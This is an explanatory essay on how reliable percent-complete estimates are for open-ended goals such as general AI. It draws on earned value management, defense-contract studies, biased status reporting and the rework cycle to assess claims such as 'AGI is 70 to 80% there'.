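# How reliable percent-complete judgments are for open-ended research goals such as general AI

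## What a percent-complete judgment says and what it leaves out

A percent-complete judgment is an estimate of what fraction of a piece of work is finished. Construction managers and software teams put these figures in status reports, and people offer them informally about theses, home repairs and whole scientific fields. People mostly use them to predict a finish date, by assuming that the rest of the work will go at the same average pace as the work so far.

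In a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. He concluded that if this was typical of AI as a whole, human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, "and maybe a great many centuries".

In April 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave a far larger fraction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI able to match people at almost any intellectual task. He said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, Brian Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*. Whether such a fraction supports a date depends first on what it is a fraction of.

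### Numerator and denominator

Percent complete is the share of the work needed for a goal that someone judges or measures to be done. It is the work done so far divided by the total work, so it means nothing unless someone knows or has guessed the total. The total is easy to overlook because "60%" looks the same on a status report whether the total comes from a priced list of jobs or a hunch.

Even a small job can have more than one percent-complete figure, depending on what is measured. *Change % complete type for earned value analysis*, a help page for Microsoft's project-planning software, gives the example of a wall of 100 stones in five rows. The first row takes 20 minutes, and each later row takes five minutes longer than the one below it because the mason has to lift the stones higher, so the whole wall takes 150 minutes. After three rows, the mason has laid 60% of the stones in 75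 minutes, which is 50% of the total time. The mason has then earned 60% of the fee if paid by the stone, or 50% if paid by the hour.

Spending can give a third figure. Suppose that the mason charges by the hour, that the stones cost as much as the labor, and that the owner bought all of them before the first row. After the third row, the owner has spent 75% of the total cost. So the wall is 60% complete by stones, 50% by minutes and 75% by dollars, and all three figures are correct.

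Managers of large projects try to get round this by pricing all the work in advance. The US Department of Energy's *DOE EVMS Gold Card* (2019), a reference sheet of formulas for project control, gives percentages for work scheduled, work complete and budget spent. These are the budgeted cost of the work due by now, the budgeted cost of the work finished, and the money paid out, each divided by the "budget at completion", the sum of the budgets for all the planned work.

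The three percentages can be compared because they share the same total, the budget at completion. A manager who sees 40% of the work complete and 55% of the budget spent knows that the job is running over budget. But if the total is wrong, all three percentages are misleading. The budget at completion is a plan, and the card has a separate entry, the "estimate at completion", for what the project now looks likely to cost. A manager can therefore correctly report 60% complete against a budget that nobody believes any longer.

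### Buildings, proofs and general AI

How far the total can be trusted depends on the goal. For a building, someone can list the jobs before work starts. The *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes one phase of a Department of Veterans Affairs medical center in Las Vegas, whose schedule held 6,098 activities. The plan required a finish by August 29, 2011. GAO simulated the effect of 20 risks on the schedule and estimated an even chance of finishing by March 1, 2012. The department accepted the building on December 14, 2011, after problems with steel and changes to the equipment requirements. The plan was about three and a half months too early and GAO's estimate two and a half months too late, even though the builders knew from the start what a medical center was.

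The proof of a stated theorem has a fixed target, since a proof either holds or fails, but the amount of work it will take is unknown. A mathematician who has proved nine of ten planned lemmas, the intermediate results on which a proof rests, might call the proof 90% complete. But the tenth lemma may turn out to be as hard as the theorem itself, or a different approach may need none of the ten and finish the job in a week. The 90% measures progress through the current plan, which is itself in doubt. A proof is thus an open-ended goal, meaning one whose total work nobody can list in advance, because finding out what must be done is part of the work. Much research and a fair amount of software are also open-ended.

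General AI is open-ended too, and people also disagree about the target. George Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* collects researchers' views on the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could give them an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than today's models and learn from far less text. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, calls the human level itself "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every test result and still disagree about percent complete. On Agüera y Arcas's view, the figure reached 100% some years ago. On Bach's, an advance that came from more data and computing power might hardly change it.

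In September 2026, five months after Brockman's "70 to 80%" remark, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman said: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports both remarks and notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Astra may well have closed the gap that Brockman saw in April, but without a stated definition, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from technical progress and how much from a less demanding idea of AGI.

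### What "general AI" and "human level" mean in the surveys

Researchers who run surveys have to write down a definition, which is an advance on the interviews. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is an inherent advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. "Every task" is a demanding standard because it includes jobs such as the electrical wiring of a new house, which respondents in the same survey thought machines would need another 17 years to manage.

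Other groups use HLMI for different targets. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used it for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence, and asked when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used an older definition, which requires only that machines carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which looks back on a forecasting survey from 2025, HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, so the total against which progress is measured excludes the electrician's work.

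The median forecaster in that 2025 survey expected HLMI in 2030, while the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave it an even chance by 2047. The two surveys defined HLMI differently, so these dates are not forecasts of the same thing. The definitions cannot account for the whole 17-year gap, though, because different people answered at different times.

Definitions of AGI also differ in which people they compare AI with. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions of AGI and related thresholds in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND. One requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's typical person. Another doesn't compare AI with people and instead requires economic or social change on the scale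 of the Industrial Revolution.

The most exact wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Even with this definition, the outcome depends on a vote, because the institute asked whether, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050.

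Small changes in wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so this ought to arrive at about the same time as HLMI. Respondents put even odds on full automation by 2116 and on HLMI by 2047. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including the order of the questions, but say they do not know which is right.

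In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic interests of the organizations trying to build it. They cite OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most". But the objection applies more strongly to the term alone than to a survey question that specifies thresholds. Sarma and colleagues treat AGI as a family of related concepts, and a percentage can make sense for one of them if the speaker names it. They also find that people with the same definition and the same data still predict very different dates, so better wording would not remove the disagreement.

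Fractional-progress questions, which ask how much of the distance from a starting point to human level has been covered, use an even narrower "human level" than questions about dates. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* describes a 2016 survey that asked each researcher about one area of AI. The starting point was where the area stood when the researcher began working in it, and human level meant software with "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". The researcher estimated what fraction of that distance the area had covered so far. Hanson asked colleagues a similar question, but specified that he meant each field as people conceived it twenty years earlier, because he feared they would otherwise look back and pick out the areas that had happened to do well. This fixes the total against which progress is measured, but it excludes abilities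 that nobody was studying twenty years earlier, including any that general AI turns out to need.

### What must hold before a fraction gives a date

The step from a fraction to a date needs a known denominator, an honest and accurate numerator, and a known speed for the remainder.

An error in the estimate of total work carries over into the percentage. If a job turns out to need 50% more work than planned, a reported 60% was really 40%. General AI has no plan that sets the total. To get from separate areas to AI as a whole, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median area reaches human level. It conceded that some areas important to general AI may not exist yet, and researchers can't report progress in those.

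The estimate of work done can be wrong even for a short, familiar job. GAO notes that an activity may have used 80% of its scheduled time with 10% of the work done. A manager who has spent seven days on a ten-day activity may call it 70% finished, which confuses effort with results. A five-day job may be at 80% with all the difficult work left for the last day. Longer jobs are harder to judge. GAO accepts 25% as a possible answer for a four-day activity but considers it "entirely ambiguous" for a fifty-day one. Instead of collecting percentages, it advises asking managers how much time remains, which they find a more natural question.

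In its guidance on interviews about project risk, GAO warns that people who fear punishment may not give their true view, and recommends keeping interviews anonymous and bosses out of the room. A researcher judging twenty years of progress in a field has no such boss, but does have a career invested in the answer. When the percentage is small, a slight change in it also makes a large difference to the time remaining. If progress continues at the same speed, an answer of 5% after twenty years leaves about 380 years to go, while 10% leaves about 180.

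A percent-complete judgment doesn't show how fast the remaining work will go. A mason who has laid 60 of the stone wall's 100 stones in 75 minutes, and expects to keep up that pace, will estimate another 50 minutes for the last 40. They take 75, because the upper rows are slower. The count and the total were exact, but the forecast was still a third below the actual time. A research field may also slow down as its easy results run out, or speed up as money, people and better tools arrive. AI Impacts assumed that each area would continue at the average rate its researchers had seen so far, and noted that the true date would come sooner if progress kept accelerating and later if it kept slowing. Hanson's estimate of a century depends on the same assumption, and he stated openly that it holds "at current rates of progress".

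## How percent-complete figures are produced and how accurate they are

Many percent-complete figures begin with a manager asking the person doing the work how far along it is. Brad Kiewel, who ran a revision of a commercial software product, describes a formula for calculating the figure in *Measuring progress in software development* (1998). Each week, developers record the hours they have spent on a task and estimate the hours remaining. Percent complete is the hours spent divided by the sum of the two, so a developer who has spent 90 hours and expects to need 10 more is counted as 90% done.

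The hours spent are recorded, but the hours remaining are the developer's estimate, so the percentage can rise when the task is no closer to completion. A developer who has worked 90 hours and expects to need 10 more reports 90%. If the developer works another 30 hours and still expects to need 10 more, the figure rises to 92%. Kiewel's remedy was to track the estimated total hours for each task and look closely at any task whose total grew.

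### Rules that replace the guess

Other managers fix in advance what earns credit, so nobody has to judge how far along an unfinished task is. The strictest method, the 0/100 rule, gives a task no credit until it is finished, so it always understates progress while any task is open. The 50/50 rule gives a task half its credit when it starts and the other half when it ends. This rewards starting tasks, and a team that has started every task and finished none is counted as 50% complete.

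Managers often measure progress on longer tasks with weighted milestones. Before work starts, the manager divides the task's credit among events that an outsider can observe, such as an approved drawing or a passed test, and the task earns each share when the event occurs. If the work consists of similar pieces, such as the stones in a wall, the manager can count them instead. In GAO's *EVM Process*, managers choose their measures before they carry out the plan, which makes it harder to switch to a more lenient rule once the work falls behind.

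Earned value is the budgeted cost of the work finished so far, to which each task adds its budget multiplied by its credit. Two ratios go with it:

- The cost performance index is earned value divided by the money spent. At 0.80, each dollar has bought 80 cents' worth of budgeted work.
- The schedule performance index is earned value divided by the budgeted value of the work that the plan called for by now.

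Analysts often forecast the final cost by dividing the total budget by the cost index. This extrapolates cost linearly, because it assumes the remaining work will run over budget by the same proportion as the work so far.

GAO's *What EVM Is* gives the example of a contractor who is to lay four miles of track in four weeks. After three weeks the contractor has laid one mile, so the job is 25% complete. The contractor has spent $2 million, which is less than planned and looks like a saving, but at that rate the four miles will cost $8 million and take 12 weeks.

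Miles of track are easy to count, but most projects also include work that is harder to measure, and the rule used to measure progress can then change the percent-complete figure a great deal. Suppose a software project has a budget of 400 hours across five tasks. The team has finished the design (budgeted at 40 hours) and a file reader (100), is working on the screens (80) and a database link (100), and has not begun testing (80). It has spent 310 hours so far. The developers think the screens are 90% done and the database link 50% done.

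Six of the eight screens work, and the link handles four of the ten data tables. Both open tasks have passed their first milestones, worth 20 hours for the screens and 30 for the link.

| Rule | Hours earned | Percent complete | Forecast of total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/100 | 140 | 35% | 886 |
| Weighted milestones | 190 | 48% | 653 |
| 50/50 | 230 | 58% | 539 |
| Counted units | 240 | 60% | 517 |
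| Developers' guesses | 262 | 66% | 473 |

All five rows describe the same team on the same day, but the lowest percentage is about half the highest, and the forecasts of total hours range from 473 to 886.

One advantage of the fixed rules over the guess is that anyone can calculate their maximum error. The two open tasks hold 180 of the 400 budgeted hours, or 45%, so the 0/100 figure can be up to 45 points too low, and the 50/50 figure up to 22.5 points off in either direction. If the team had split its work into 20-hour tasks and kept two open at a time, those limits would be 10 and 5 points.

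Kiewel followed the same principle and kept most tasks between 40 and 100 hours. But this method works only if someone can list the tasks, and the limits hold only relative to the planned budget.

### Does the cost index settle at 20%?

In January 1991 the US government canceled the A-12, a Navy stealth bomber that was $1 billion over its contract price and at least a year late. Chester Beach, who led the Navy's inquiry, relied on the Pentagon's experience that a contract's cost index hardly ever improves once work is under way. Similarly, Christensen reports in *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* that, in a review of more than 500 contracts, those over budget when 15% complete were highly unlikely to recover. If this holds, earned value gives a useful warning while most of the work remains.

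In *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), Christensen and Heise tested whether the cumulative index stays stable, using 155 contracts from 44 defense programs between 1971 and 1991. They called the index stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values from then until the end of the contract differed by less than 0.2. The index was stable from 20% complete in 134 contracts (86%) and from 50% complete in 153. After stabilizing, it drifted downward in 126 contracts and upward in 29, so a forecast based on the index was closer to a lower bound on the final cost than to a midpoint.

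*EAC Evaluation Methods* (Christensen and Templin, 2002) later overstated this result, reporting that the index had stayed within the 0.2 band for all 155 contracts, although it had left the band in 21 of them.

The 1993 definition of a stable index also allowed a wide band. Suppose a $100 million contract does its first 20% exactly on budget, and each dollar after that buys only 80 cents' worth of work. The remaining $80 million of work then costs $100 million, so the contract finishes 20% over budget and its cumulative index falls from 1.00 to 0.83. Under the 1993 definition, that index still counts as stable from 20% complete.

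Christensen and Heise acknowledged that a cumulative index moves slowly because each new month adds only a little to a record that grows longer as the contract goes on. When they calculated the index from recent work alone, most of the stability disappeared. Even after the halfway point, a three-month index was stable in only 10 of the 155 contracts, and a six-month index in 50. A steady cumulative index is therefore weak evidence that the work itself proceeds at a steady rate.

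Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, repeated the test on 209 contracts from 1987 to 2012. Under the 1993 definition, 83% of the contracts were stable from 20% complete, almost the same result as before. Most handbooks quote a different definition, in which the final index must be within 0.10 of its value at the point being tested. Under that definition, only 56% of the contracts were stable at 20% complete, and the share did not reach 80% until 55% complete.

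The sample of 209 also leaves out the contracts whose original budget, the denominator of percent complete, had most clearly proved wrong. Petter and colleagues started from 822 contracts and, following earlier practice, removed 165 whose managers had abandoned the original budget and set a new one. Nobody can tell at 20% complete which contracts will be rebudgeted, so a manager who applies the rule to an ongoing contract has worse odds than 56%.

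The index settles even later outside large defense contracts. Petter and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael of 45 smaller information technology and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia, where the index usually became stable very late, often after 80% complete. Henderson and Zwikael also argued that the rule fails within the Pentagon's own portfolio, but this evidence is much weaker because they judged it by eye from scatterplots in an unpublished study. Clayson, Thal and White (2018), in *Cost performance index stability*, found that the index for environmental clean-up projects did not settle until 41% of the way through their duration.

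The rule holds better on average than for individual contracts. Christensen and Templin measured how far the index moved between 20% complete and the last report in 240 defense contracts. The average change, up or down, was 0.085 in contracts that finished by the end of 1991, 0.067 in those that started after that, and 0.117 in the 41 that started before that date and finished after it. The first two averages are under 0.10, but individual changes varied by about as much as the averages, which means many contracts must have moved by more than 0.10.

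The kind of work matters most for open-ended goals. Petter and colleagues found that production contracts, which repeat a known design, had steadier cost indices than development contracts up to about 60% complete. In *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts*, Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) found that forecasts of final cost for 27 long development contracts did not come within 10% of the actual cost until the contracts were about 70% complete. Earlier studies of broader samples had put that point at 50% to 55%.

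These contractors had a written specification, a priced plan and accounting rules that the government enforced. General AI has none of these, so if the pattern in the contracts extends to it, a percent-complete figure for general AI should be less reliable than any of the contractors' figures.

### Why the schedule index fails late

The schedule index, the natural tool for dates, always ends at 1.00, the value for a project exactly on time, however late the project is. This happens because the index divides the work done by the work planned by that point, and at the end of any project both equal the total budget.

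Suppose a plan calls for $100,000 of work a month for ten months, and the team works steadily but takes fourteen. After seven months it has earned $500,000 against a planned $700,000, so the index is 0.71. The planned total stops growing at $1 million after month ten, so the index then rises even though the team never speeds up. It is 0.93 after thirteen months, when the team has earned about $929,000, and reaches 1.00 when the work finishes in month fourteen, four months late.

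In 2003 Walt Lipke proposed a fix called earned schedule. It divides the time by which the plan would have reached the value earned so far by the time actually spent, instead of comparing two amounts of money. After 13 months the team has earned what the plan expected by month 9.3, and 9.3 divided by 13 is 0.71. At the end the ratio is 10 divided by 14, still 0.71.

Crumrine (2013), in *A Comparison of Earned Value Management and Earned Schedule as Schedule Predictors*, tested both methods on 64 Air Force contracts, none of which finished by its original date. He counted an index below 0.90 as a warning. The usual earned value index was below 0.90 on 12 contracts at 20% complete and on one at 90% complete, while the earned schedule index was below 0.90 on 20 contracts at both points. Across all 1,087 readings, earned schedule was closer to the final result 57% of the time and the usual index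 37%, and the rest were ties.

Earned schedule is clearly the better of the two, but it had not flagged 44 of the 64 late contracts even when they were 90% complete. Crumrine chose the 0.90 threshold, and a stricter one would have flagged more. Earned schedule also takes time to settle, and Petter and colleagues found that contracts had to be about 75% complete before the current value was within 0.10 of the final one for four in five of them. Vuu and colleagues found earned schedule no better than the ordinary measures for forecasting final cost.

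Lipke's method corrects the comparison with the plan. It still takes the planned total as given and accepts whatever credit the managers have claimed.

### The person who reports the figure

When the A-12 program was 48% complete, its cost index was 0.76, which means that it had spent about 63% of its budget. To finish within budget, the contractor would have had to do the remaining 52% of the work with 37% of the money, at nearly twice its efficiency so far. Government analysts estimated final costs up to $1 billion higher than the contractor's figure. According to Christensen and Heise, routine analysis had revealed the adverse trends, but senior civilian officials never learned how serious they were.

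*The challenge of accurate software project status reporting* (Snow and Keil, 2002) describes a two-stage model of how percent-complete figures go wrong. The manager may first misjudge the project's status and then slant the report. For example, a manager might think a project that is 50% complete is 60% complete, and report 70%. The two errors can also cancel out. If the manager thinks the same project is 40% complete and adds ten points, the reported figure is correct by accident.

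*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) uses the same model and calls the combined effect of error and slant "distortion." Its calculations give very large gaps between true and reported status, and the size of the gaps depends heavily on the slant. Training managers to judge progress better would therefore solve only part of the problem.

An invented example shows how this affects an executive who relies on the reports. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 projects are in serious trouble. Managers notice the trouble in 16 of them and report it in 10, and every healthy project gets a good report. The executive then reads 90 good reports, 10 of which are for projects in trouble. A good report therefore lowers the chance that a project is in trouble only from 20% to 11%.

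*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, a 2014 article in MIT Sloan Management Review by Keil and three co-authors, drew on 14 of their own studies. In one of these, Keil and colleagues reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers and found that they wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so more than 40% of all reports were too optimistic and fewer than 20% too pessimistic. The sample is small, and the result shows how often reports were biased but not by how much. A report that rounds 78% up to 80% and one that turns 40% into 80% would both count as biased.

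Researchers call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. Experiments on it typically describe a troubled software project, vary the circumstances, and ask people whether they would report the trouble. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* lists several circumstances that researchers have examined: the climate in the organization, how much more the manager knows than the boss, how urgent the matter is, and who is to blame. Such experiments can help explain why people keep quiet, but they can't establish how many real reports are false, because the participants have no job or bonus at stake.

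Surveys of working managers come closer to practice. One of the 14 studies, by Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009), surveyed 561 project managers about their relationship with the executives they report to. The executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive, and how well the executive communicated all directly affected selective reporting. Optimistic slanting lowered the quality of reports, and better reporting went with better project performance. *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, a software practitioner's commentary on the 2014 article, quotes the findings that people report less accurately to more powerful sponsors and misreport more when they trust the executive less.

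Putting a senior person in charge of an important project can make its status reports less accurate, and so can sending in auditors. The commentary quotes the 2014 article's warning of a "dysfunctional cycle" in which staff respond to an audit by becoming less open. But *Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009) surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on government computer systems and found biased reporting more likely on projects that were large, important and short of controls. The two results are compatible if checking what has been delivered makes reports more accurate and signalling distrust makes them less accurate, but neither study tested that directly.

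Executives can also make it plain that they don't want an accurate figure. Kiewel's system impressed his managers at first. But when they set a release date, the developers' task lists usually showed that meeting it would take heroic efforts. After this happened several times, the managers stopped asking for the lists and simply told the developers to begin.

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, is a well-known case of progress reports not matching a project's actual state. The $630 million project opened to the public on October 1, 2013, and for weeks many people could not use it properly. An outside consulting firm had given a clear warning in late March, and some high-ranking White House officials heard about its findings in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track, and accused the contractors and the administration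 of withholding information. After the launch, the White House spokesman Eric Schultz said nobody had anticipated "the size and scope of the problems".

Deliberate slanting may not account for all of it. Officials were changing requirements less than two weeks before the opening, and the test schedule was too short to find out whether the parts worked together. Someone could have reported in good faith that most of the parts were finished. In Snow and Keil's model, the early warning suggests a slant and the lack of testing suggests an error, but the public record does not show how much each contributed.

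### Figures that nobody can check

In all these cases somebody could eventually compare the report with the project. The government could audit the A-12's accounts, and users could try the website. Nobody can make such a comparison for a claim that general AI is 70 to 80% complete. Without a list of the remaining tasks, the 0/100 rule, weighted milestones and counted units cannot be applied. The number is a worker's guess like those Kiewel collected, but without the recorded hours that his formula was partly based on. An outside auditor would also have to guess the total amount of work.

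Percent-complete figures for general AI may also be biased. Work on general AI is large and important, and nobody controls how its leaders measure progress. Anandasivam and Premm associated these conditions with biased reports. A company president who speaks to investors and recruits also has a reason to name a high figure. It is reasonable to suspect that such figures are too high, but the size of the bias is unknown. The study of 56 managers gives no average, and even a precise average for software managers would not carry over to people who run AI laboratories, so someone who hears "75%" has no sound basis for marking it down to 60% rather than 30%.

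Anonymous surveys should reduce deliberate slanting of estimates, but honest respondents can still misjudge how far the work has progressed. Averaging many answers reduces only the part of the error that varies from person to person. If everyone in a field overlooks the same missing ability, the average will be too high no matter how many people respond.

Repeated reports from the same person are somewhat more useful than a single one. Suppose a manager always adds 20 points to the true figure, and the project moves from 40% to 50% complete in a year. The reports go from 60% to 70%, which gives the right pace but understates the remaining work, so the project seems to need three more years when it needs five. The manager can't keep adding 20 points, though, because no report can go above 100%. When the manager reports 95%, the project is 75% complete, and the reported figure can rise by only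 5 more points while a quarter of the work remains.

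## Why projects slip late

A reported percentage can stall near the top even when nobody exaggerates it. In what software managers call the 90% syndrome, they report a project as about 90% complete for much of its real duration. *An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Software Size Increase* (Baker, 1992) quotes Baber's description of how programmers' estimates of the finished fraction rise as planned to 80–90%, then rise very slowly until the task is complete.

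Ford and Sterman (2003), in *The Liar's Club*, describe two chip-design projects at a semiconductor maker, which they call Python and Rattlesnake. Python was due in week 39. It stayed close to schedule until week 20 and was 73% complete at the deadline. Its pace then halved, from 1.8 percentage points a week to 0.9, and it finished in week 69. Rattlesnake was 79% complete at its deadline in week 34 and finished in week 81.

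Linear extrapolation does badly at this stage. At Python's deadline, a rate of 1.8 percentage points a week implied 15 more weeks for the last 27 points, but they took 30. Rattlesnake had averaged 2.3 points a week, which implied nine more weeks, but it took 47. Both projects stalled well short of 90%, so the 90% in the syndrome's name is only approximate.

### An underestimate that nobody notices

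Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, used a computer simulation of software development to analyze a NASA project. He traced the syndrome to two causes acting together. The estimate of the job was too low, and managers could measure progress only roughly because so little of it was visible.

Either cause would do much less damage alone. Suppose a job is twice as big as planned but the team can see its output. After spending 10% of the budget, the team will see that it has finished only 5% of the work, and the manager can correct the plan while most of the budget remains. If the team can't see its output but the estimate is right, it can report the share of the schedule that has passed as its progress, and the reports will be accurate.

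Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, describes the simulation in more detail. He based it on a field study of project managers in five organizations, and it has more than 100 causal links. A late slip develops in these steps:

1. Managers estimate the size of the job too low and set the budget and the date to match.
2. Programmers can't tell what fraction of an unfinished program they have written, so they divide the time they have spent by the time in the budget.
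3. The resulting figure follows the plan whatever the team achieves. Abdel-Hamid calls such status reports "nothing more than an echo of the original plan", and managers who read them see no reason to change anything.
4. Toward the end, finished work becomes easier to see and the budget runs low. Only then do people find out how productive the team has been.
5. Managers divide the work remaining by the time remaining to find out how many people they need. They hire, postpone the date, or do both.
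6. New people are less productive than experienced ones, who also lose time training them. Progress can therefore slow just when managers need it to speed up, and their next calculation calls for still more people.

The software for NASA's DE-A satellite was planned at 16,000 program instructions, 1,100 man-days of work and 320 working days. The finished system had 24,400 instructions and took 2,200 man-days and 380 working days. Anyone who measured progress as the share of budgeted man-days used would have reported 90% after 990 man-days, when the project had used 45% of its eventual total.

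Although DE-A's managers saw the project growing, they kept the planned date through most of the design and coding and added staff instead. Abdel-Hamid cites an explanation from Tom DeMarco, a writer on software management, that a manager who re-estimates early may have to do it again later and look bad twice. NASA also required finished software 90 days before the launch, so the managers hired heavily toward the end. The project finished 19% late but used twice the planned effort, so someone who watched only the date would have thought the original estimate nearly right.

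Abdel-Hamid also argues that the first estimate partly determines how much work a project takes. A tight schedule calls for a larger team, which spends more of its time on training and communication. The total work used to calculate percent complete therefore depends partly on the managers' initial guess.

The simulation closely reproduced how staffing, schedule and cost estimates changed over time on NASA's DE-A project, although NASA was not one of the five organizations in the field study. This is good evidence that the steps above can produce a late slip, but one project can't show how often they do.

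Asking people how much time remains, as GAO recommends, doesn't fully solve the problem. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes developers who admit that a task has overrun but repeatedly underestimate what is left.

Abdel-Hamid then simulated two possible cures, and Baker, whose master's thesis he supervised, tested the effect of better visibility on people. Baker had graduate students at the Naval Postgraduate School manage a simulated NASA project initially estimated at 396 tasks and 320 days. Every 40 simulated days they read a status report, chose a staff level and revised the cost estimate. For one group the project grew gradually to 610 tasks by day 100. The other group saw no growth until after day 80, when a message announced that new requirements had raised the total to 610.

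Baker concluded that greater visibility significantly improved the schedule, but the experiment is only an indirect test because it compared gradual with sudden growth. The students also earned the same extra credit regardless of how well they managed the project.

### The rework cycle

Poor visibility hides how much work people have finished. It can also hide whether the finished work is any good. Rework is work that people counted as done and must do again because it was flawed, and Cooper (1993), in *The Rework Cycle*, made it the center of a model of large projects. Kenneth Cooper was a consultant whose group had simulated dozens of them. His model divides a project's work into four pools:

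- Work to be done is work that nobody has started.
- Work really done is sound, and nobody will have to return to it.
- Undiscovered rework contains errors that nobody has found, so managers count it as done.
- Known rework contains errors that somebody has found, and staff must do it again.

All tasks begin as work to be done. When staff complete a task, it becomes work really done if it is sound, or undiscovered rework if it is flawed. Someone discovers the flaw when they test the work or try to build on it, which Cooper says can be months or even years later. The task then becomes known rework, and staff redo it. Some of the repairs are flawed too, so staff may have to redo a task several times.

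Cooper uses "quality" for the share of completed work that will never need redoing. At a quality of 0.20, a project takes five times the effort of doing everything once. He reported how many extra rounds of work different kinds of project needed, and the other columns of this table are calculated from his figures.

| Type of project | Extra rounds of work | Total effort (one round = 1) | Quality |
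|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | almost none to 1.5 | up to 2.5 | 0.40 or more |
| Design of power plants, warships and similar | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 0.29 to 0.67 |
| Electronic systems | 1 to 9 | 2 to 10 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Advanced military aircraft and similar | 4 or more | 5 or more | 0.20 or less |

Cooper found that projects attempting bigger technological leaps generally needed more rework. He acknowledged that companies rarely call in consultants when a project is running smoothly, so typical projects probably do better than the ones in his sample.

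The effect on percent complete is easiest to see in a simple case. Take a project of 100 equal tasks. Suppose that 30% of all work is flawed, including repairs, and that flaws come to light only in testing. The team works through 100 tasks and testing reveals 30 bad ones. It redoes those 30 and 9 are still bad, then 2.7 of the 9, and so on. If one task-effort is the effort of doing one task once, the total is

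100 + 30 + 9 + 2.7 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 143 task-efforts.

A manager who counts every untested task as done will report the following:

| Point in the project | Task-efforts spent | Reported complete | Really complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 tasks worked through | 90 | 90% | 63% |
| All 100 worked through | 100 | 100% | 70% |
| After the first test | 100 | 70% | 70% |
| 30 tasks redone | 130 | 100% | 91% |
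| After the second test | 130 | 91% | 91% |
| 9 tasks redone | 139 | 100% | 97% |

When the manager reports 90%, the team has spent 90 of 143 task-efforts, or 63%. If the team completes ten tasks a week, the manager will expect to finish in one more week, but the project will need more than five.

The forecast fails because the team discovers the flaws late. If the team found each bad task as soon as it was finished, the manager would report 63 tasks done after 90 task-efforts, and linear extrapolation would give the correct total of 143. Real projects are likely to do worse than this example, which assumes that a flaw spoils only its own task. In Cooper's projects, people build on flawed work before anyone notices, and then have to redo some of the later work too.

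The true figure depends on how much of the work is flawed. If 10% is flawed, a reported 90% is really 81%, and if 50% is flawed, it is 45%. In the abstract of his third article, Cooper gives the example of a company that reports a project as 90% complete when it is really 70% complete. In the article itself, he puts the true figure at 75 or 80% for a typical case. In the simple example, true figures of 70 to 80% would mean that 22% to 11% of the work was flawed.

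Cooper also describes a client with a 1,000-person project that seemed to be two-thirds to three-quarters complete. A year later it seemed to have got no further, and the manager called this the "Lost Year". According to Cooper, the project had really been about 30% complete when its managers reported 70%. It reached about 60% during the year, but the reported figure stayed near 70% because the staff were also finding old errors. At that year's pace, the remaining 40 points would have taken another 16 months, but the managers could not have estimated this from the reported figures, which showed no progress.

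Another client usually waited until work was largely complete before testing the parts together, and it kept missing its product launch dates. After it began testing much earlier, it spent more on testing, but the total time and cost fell and the launch dates became more dependable. Cooper says managers found the early discoveries "a bit scary", which is understandable, because finding a flaw lowers the reported percentage.

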